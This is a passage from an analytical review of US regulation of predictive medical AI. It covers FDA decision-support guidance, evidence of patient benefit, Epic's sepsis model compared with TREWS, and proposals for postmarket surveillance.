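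Otherwise the two proposals mostly agree. Under both, oversight continues after clearance, and the fifth standard's regular audits could be one form of the monitoring that Babic and colleagues wanted. The main difference is that Parikh and colleagues also wanted strong evidence of benefit before sale. Monitoring cannot easily replace that evidence, because an alert in use changes the outcomes against which it would be checked. If a sepsis alert leads a nurse to treat a patient early and the patient never deteriorates, a simple audit may count the alert as false, so an effective alert can appear to be getting worse.

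The FDA has so far done more to approve changes in advance, which Babic and colleagues wanted less of, than to monitor products in use. Its method for approving changes in advance is final and backed by statute, while most of its work on monitoring is still advice or questions. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a missed prediction rarely looks like a malfunction, because some patients get worse even when the predictions are right. The FDA appears to recognize this gap, because in its 2024 guidance it asks makers how they will track misdiagnoses that do not count as adverse events. It also asks how they will notice changes in particular groups of patients, and whether they can return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. These are good audit questions, but they apply only to makers who want a change control plan.

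Six and a half years after the *Science* article called for audits, the FDA was still seeking advice on how to do them. On 30 September 2025, it asked the public how to measure and evaluate the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response.

In September 2022, the FDA also ended the precertification pilot to which Parikh and colleagues had hoped to attach their standards. It concluded that such an approach would need new legislation, confirming the three senators' doubts about the agency's legal authority.

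### Which algorithms do the rules reach?

These rules don't affect products that the FDA doesn't review. Fewer than 2% of the AI devices it has authorized are prognostic, meaning they forecast what will happen to a patient. Most of the others analyze images or signals to find something already there. Hospitals may use prognostic algorithms more often than that figure suggests. Many of these tools run inside electronic health records, and the hospital or its records supplier may have built them without FDA review.

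Whether the FDA should review predictive algorithms depends largely on the exemption for clinical decision support (CDS) software in the 21st Century Cures Act. In final guidance issued in 2022, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. Software generally still counted as a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease, recommended a single course of action or supported an urgent decision. In principle, this put many predictive algorithms under the agency's authority. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

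The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 with another final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency now applies "enforcement discretion" to certain prediction software, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). Such software may still legally be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against its maker. The same policy covers some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

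Lawyers disagree about how large a change this is. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while Sheppard Mullin sees a significant shift in the agency's approach to digital health. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the changes more than minor and says it was unusual for the FDA not to ask for public comment first. The updates clearly move away from the 2019 paper's proposals. An urgent sepsis alert probably still counts as a device, because a nurse has little time to review the basis for it. A less urgent prediction, such as a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease, is more likely to escape review.

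In December 2023, the federal health-IT office finalized a rule, known as HTI-1, that covers some of the software the FDA does not regulate. From January 2025, it required developers of certified electronic health records to give users information about the predictive tools they supply. This information includes the data used to develop each tool, its performance on outside data, its fairness, how often the developer checks it, and any studies of its effect on outcomes such as death or length of stay.

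The disclosures that HTI-1 requires resemble the five standards more closely than any single FDA document does. But the rule does not require good results, and a developer with no outcome studies can comply by stating that the information is not available. In December 2025 the health-IT office proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove these requirements.

The FDA also lets some devices reach patients before it has authorized them. Its TEMPO pilot, which is linked to Medicare's ACCESS payment model, lets participating companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization, according to MedTech Dive. ACCESS pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions and ties payment to patients' results. One TEMPO participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

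ACCESS is closer to the endpoint standard than a normal clearance in one respect, because it pays companies for results such as lower blood pressure rather than for accurate predictions. But the evidence comes after patients have started using the product, and it may be misleading without a comparison group, because people tend to enroll when their blood pressure is high and some would have improved anyway.

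Language models have no separate rules yet. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the 2026 decision-support guidance does not specifically mention AI, so a language model must meet the same four conditions as any other software to be exempt. A model that suggests treatments to a doctor from written notes may be exempt if the doctor can check the basis for each suggestion, but one that advises patients or interprets scans is not. Checking may be hard because a model can give a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

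In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). It suggests basing requirements on how much a device's output matters clinically and how independently the device acts, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026). Before sale, a device might undergo a "competency assessment" loosely modeled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. After sale, the maker might have to monitor both its product and the underlying general-purpose model, which another company may change without warning.

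According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the paper poses 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA plans to write draft guidance on generative AI during fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

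## How was the proposal received, and what has the evidence since shown?

The proposal won early support from Eric Topol, founder and director of the Scripps Research Translational Institute, who did not help write it. Topol told Axios that the timing was "very smart", because few devices contained such algorithms yet. He agreed with the proposal's main point, that an algorithm can work as designed and still not help patients, and added that one with faulty variables can harm them. An FDA spokesperson could not comment on the paper but said the agency was working on a framework for AI in medicine, which its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, had mentioned in 2018.

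Schulz and colleagues soon cited the article in a commentary on the "limited regulatory oversight" of predictive algorithms. They grouped it with a *Lancet* article by Collins and Moons and with FDA draft guidance, as early attempts to work out how researchers should report on these algorithms and how regulators should treat them. They were probably about right to credit it with helping to raise these questions. It is hard to credit the article with what the FDA did next, because the agency was already working on its framework when the article appeared.

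### How many products have evidence of benefit?

Parikh and colleagues claimed that makers were selling predictive algorithms without showing that patients benefited. In 2019 they had only a few examples, such as WAVE, but several groups have since counted how often this happens.

In 2021, James Zou's group at Stanford reported that 126 of 130 AI devices had only retrospective studies, in which researchers run the software on stored records or images. In 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices, and MedTech Dive reported that 144 of the 292 devices with validation data had retrospective studies. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which surveyed the FDA's summaries for 691 devices, found randomized trials reported for six devices and patient outcomes for three.

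The largest count is in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, which Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues published in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026. They listed every AI device the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025, followed the trial registration numbers in the FDA's device summaries, and searched PubMed for device names alongside words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. Twelve had posted results, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Three (0.2%) had a trial whose main endpoint was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness, disability or quality of life.

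Twenty-five of the 34 trials enrolled fewer than 500 people, and companies sponsored all but two. Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup of patients, and only three of those covered race or ethnicity, so most of the trials could not have revealed the kind of bias that Parikh and colleagues wanted makers to look for.

Three is a minimum, because Abulibdeh and colleagues did not systematically look for unregistered studies and could not open every FDA summary. Their method would also tend to miss trials that began after clearance, since the summary would usually predate them. The survey of 691 devices also used FDA summaries, so its similar result is not fully independent confirmation.

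Abulibdeh and colleagues also define a patient outcome more strictly than Parikh and colleagues did in 2019. They class diagnostic accuracy as a surrogate, whereas Parikh and colleagues would have accepted the number of misdiagnoses as an endpoint. Of the 34 trials, 28 had accuracy or another surrogate as their main endpoint, and some of those might have met the 2019 standard for endpoints.

The denominator is also a problem, because radiology accounts for 78% of the devices and some of that software does jobs like measuring an organ, for which hardly anyone would demand a survival trial. Few of the 1,357 devices are prognostic. The researchers also did not compare AI devices with other devices, so the lack of trials may have more to do with 510(k) clearance than with AI. But even if the true number of devices with a trial on patient outcomes were twenty times the researchers' count, more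 than 95% would still have none.

It is less clear whether the missing studies lead to worse products. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* found that devices that reached the market without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. This suggests that they do, but a company that skips validation may be careless in other ways too, and a recall can concern a software fault that no clinical trial would have found.

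### Epic's sepsis model

Navathe warned in 2019 that a sepsis algorithm could end up telling doctors what they already suspected. The warning turned out to describe rather well the sepsis model that Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, had released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, apparently without any FDA review of it.

An external validation of a sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations found an AUC of 0.63. The model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients, as Abulibdeh and colleagues note.

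*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives a second set of figures that explains much of the failure. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. That figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These look like AUCs written as percentages, in which case 53% is barely better than chance. The model was mostly detecting that clinicians already suspected sepsis. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023.

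Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 patient encounters, about 3% of which involved sepsis. The first version ran silently for comparison.

| | Original model | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
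| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with each model set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Wong and colleagues suspect that the original did badly partly because it used antibiotics as an input. So they also tested how well version 2 did before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis by ordering antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians recognized sepsis, depending on the health system.

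This is close to the comparison that the benchmark standard requires, and version 2 does much better on it than its predecessor's results suggested it would. But even at the best site, about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis. The score at which the model caught 60% of cases also varied between sites, from 14 to 37 out of 100, even though each site had first tuned the model on its own records. A hospital that used another hospital's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts.

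The study measured accuracy, not whether the alerts helped patients. In August 2025, three years after the update, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the better model, version 2, but more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

### A sepsis alert with better evidence

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins, is the usual counterexample. A prospective study at five hospitals followed 6,877 patients who met the criteria for sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of death was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). Medical Xpress (2022) reported a difference of 4.5 points for patients whom the system also flagged as high-risk, and noted that several of the study's authors had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which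 sells this kind of software.

So researchers can collect evidence on deaths for a predictive algorithm, but this evidence is limited because they did not randomly assign which alerts clinicians would confirm quickly. A nurse on a quiet ward may both confirm an alert sooner and look after the patient better, and a patient with textbook sepsis is easier to recognize and to treat. The researchers also compared quick and slow responses to the same system. They did not include a group whose doctors worked without the alert, as the benchmark standard requires.

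A cluster-randomized trial at a hospital in Thailand compared alerts with standard care, assigning groups of patients rather than individuals to each. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. Earlier antibiotics are a surrogate for survival, but a more convincing one than vital-sign instability because doctors have independent reasons to want them. The Thai trial therefore has a better design than the TREWS study but a weaker endpoint.

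*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of TREWS's advantage over Epic's model to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design TREWS, but acknowledges that the two systems differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. If the clinicians' involvement did make much of the difference, that supports the standard on interventions, because they could work out in advance what staff would do with an alert.

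### Cost, and the tools the FDA never sees

The cost of trials is an obvious objection to the 2019 standards. Obermeyer has since said that consultants and regulatory experts for an FDA authorization cost nearly $1 million under the present rules, which seldom require an outcome trial. A large manufacturer can absorb this cost more easily than a start-up or a university laboratory. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that running a trial across several hospitals means working with different record systems and training staff at each one, and that the manufacturer may have replaced the software by the time the results arrive.

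They would spread the required testing over time. Before clearance, a maker would test its product retrospectively on diverse data. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in ordinary clinical work. Afterwards, it would run a trial of at least 2,000, with patient outcomes as endpoints. A small company could then earn some revenue before paying for the largest study.

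However, a trial of 2,000 patients could easily miss a modest effect. Suppose that all of them had sepsis, half were treated by doctors who had the alert, and 15% of the other half died. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the alert cut deaths to a little under 11%. It would very likely miss a fall from 15% to 14%, as in the earlier worked example, even though that fall would be worth having. For alerts with modest effects, regulators may have to choose between very large trials and endpoints such as time to treatment. Trials with such endpoints can be quick; Parikh's own trial of mortality predictions, for example, took 20 weeks.

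Chouffani El Fassi told MedTech Dive that makers have a commercial reason to produce evidence even when the law doesn't require it, because a lack of evidence could slow adoption. The history of Epic's model suggests that this pressure is weak. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had shown how it performed, and Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them.

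Tougher FDA standards would also do little about tools the agency does not review. Stern and Price (2019), in *Regulatory oversight, causal inference, and safe and effective health care machine learning*, identified two groups of such tools, exempt decision support and "laboratory-developed tests" that a single health system builds and uses itself. They put TREWS and Duke's Sepsis Watch in the second group, and noted that the FDA had authority over such tests but had long held back from using it. So the best-known failure and the best-known success among sepsis alerts both seem to have arisen outside FDA review. Stern and Price hoped that good FDA standards would spread to unregulated products by example. That depends on hospitals asking every supplier for the same evidence, and they have not been very demanding so far.

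### Obermeyer's testimony to Congress

In his *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*, dated 6 December 2025, Obermeyer defended his call for tests on new, representative data. He argued that regulators can measure the quality of a prediction directly, because an AI system predicts something measurable and anyone with suitable data can check whether it is right. The FDA could run these tests itself or work with professional societies.

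Obermeyer also wanted Congress to change the law. He called software "obviously not a medical device" and the exemptions in the 21st Century Cures Act arbitrary. For example, an algorithm that reads electrocardiograms is a device, while one that uses laboratory results for the same purpose is exempt. He proposed exempting all predictive algorithms from device regulation, including those that use images and physiological signals, as long as they meet performance and safety standards that depend on their risk.

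Obermeyer's main example was an algorithm that he and his colleagues trained to predict sudden cardiac death from an electrocardiogram. Doctors can prevent many of these deaths with an implanted defibrillator. But two-thirds of the defibrillators they implant never fire, while hundreds of thousands of people die each year without one. Better predictions could help doctors give the devices to the patients who need them. Under the present rules, he said, his laboratory would have to form a company just to raise the money for clearance.

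Relying on accuracy is a large departure from the 2019 paper. But in a footnote, Obermeyer limits the claim to the kind of evaluation the FDA already does, and says that a randomized trial is needed to understand how a tool affects patients' health. He therefore still seems to accept the reasoning behind the endpoint standard, though he no longer makes that trial a condition of reaching the market. Both texts insist on representative data and checks for bias, and in the testimony he criticizes FDA-authorized devices for relying on small datasets from single sites.

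Obermeyer would rely on Medicare for much of the work of rewarding useful products, through payments based on the value an algorithm creates. Abulibdeh and colleagues also want insurers to pay for demonstrated benefit, but Obermeyer's version is looser. He suggests that a certain level of predictive performance could qualify a product for payment as well as for approval. If Medicare did that, a maker could be paid without anyone having run the trial mentioned in his footnote.

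Measuring predictions is also less straightforward than Obermeyer suggests. Epic's original model scored 87% or 53% depending on which data the evaluators let it use, and a public benchmark that used the wrong data would have ranked a poor product highly. In the heading of his section on the FDA, Obermeyer asks whether an AI predicts "what it says it does". The algorithm in his own study of racial bias met that standard, since it was meant to predict costs and did. An evaluator would also have to ask whether an algorithm predicts the right thing, which brings back the question of endpoints.

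Obermeyer has disclosed a stake in the outcome. He co-founded Dandelion Health, which holds a large set of health data and is working with the American Heart Association to evaluate AI for heart disease. A rule that made testing on new, representative data the main requirement would probably bring such a company business. His argument doesn't depend on his stake, but the stake is a reason to want more than one evaluator.

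### Causal inference and targeted surveillance

Stern and Price, writing nine months after the *Science* article, also used biomarkers as a precedent but drew a different lesson. They wanted the FDA to encourage causal inference, which uses statistical methods to distinguish what produces an outcome from what merely occurs alongside it. As in the invented sepsis example, a model that relies on orders for blood cultures can fail where doctors order them later. The effects of infection on the body should be much the same in any hospital, so a model built on those effects has a better chance of working somewhere new.

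Causal methods would help most with the standard on inputs. They would help less with the endpoint standard, because a model can correctly identify causes and still predict a condition that nobody can treat. Stern and Price say that causal methods cannot fully solve the problem of biased or unrepresentative data, and that developers may sometimes need more transparent algorithms to use these methods.

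Coleman and Pencina (2025) discuss oversight after sale in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute. Pencina is the chief data scientist at Duke Health. They accept that review before sale is not enough for some AI, but they worry that heavy monitoring would slow useful products and favor rich health systems over poor ones. They would therefore monitor only devices that could do meaningful harm and whose outputs are unpredictable, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs.

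Devices that adapt to new data would undergo the maker's original test again at lengthening intervals, so that stable products need less attention over time. Hospitals would collect errors and safety events from real use of devices whose models have unpredictability built in. Hospitals with the same device would pool their results in a registry, without exchanging patients' records, and the registry would alert the FDA to problems. Participation would be voluntary, and Coleman and Pencina expect makers to join partly out of fear of lawsuits.

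The registry resembles the Sentinel-style system that Parikh and colleagues wanted, and it could hold the information about alerts and errors that insurance claims lack. The criterion for inclusion is more doubtful, because a locked model always gives the same output for the same input but is still subject to drift. Repeating the original test would not reveal the drift because the test data stay the same. Epic's first sepsis model was a form of logistic regression and so was predictable in this sense. It would probably have fallen outside the extra surveillance, even though it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.
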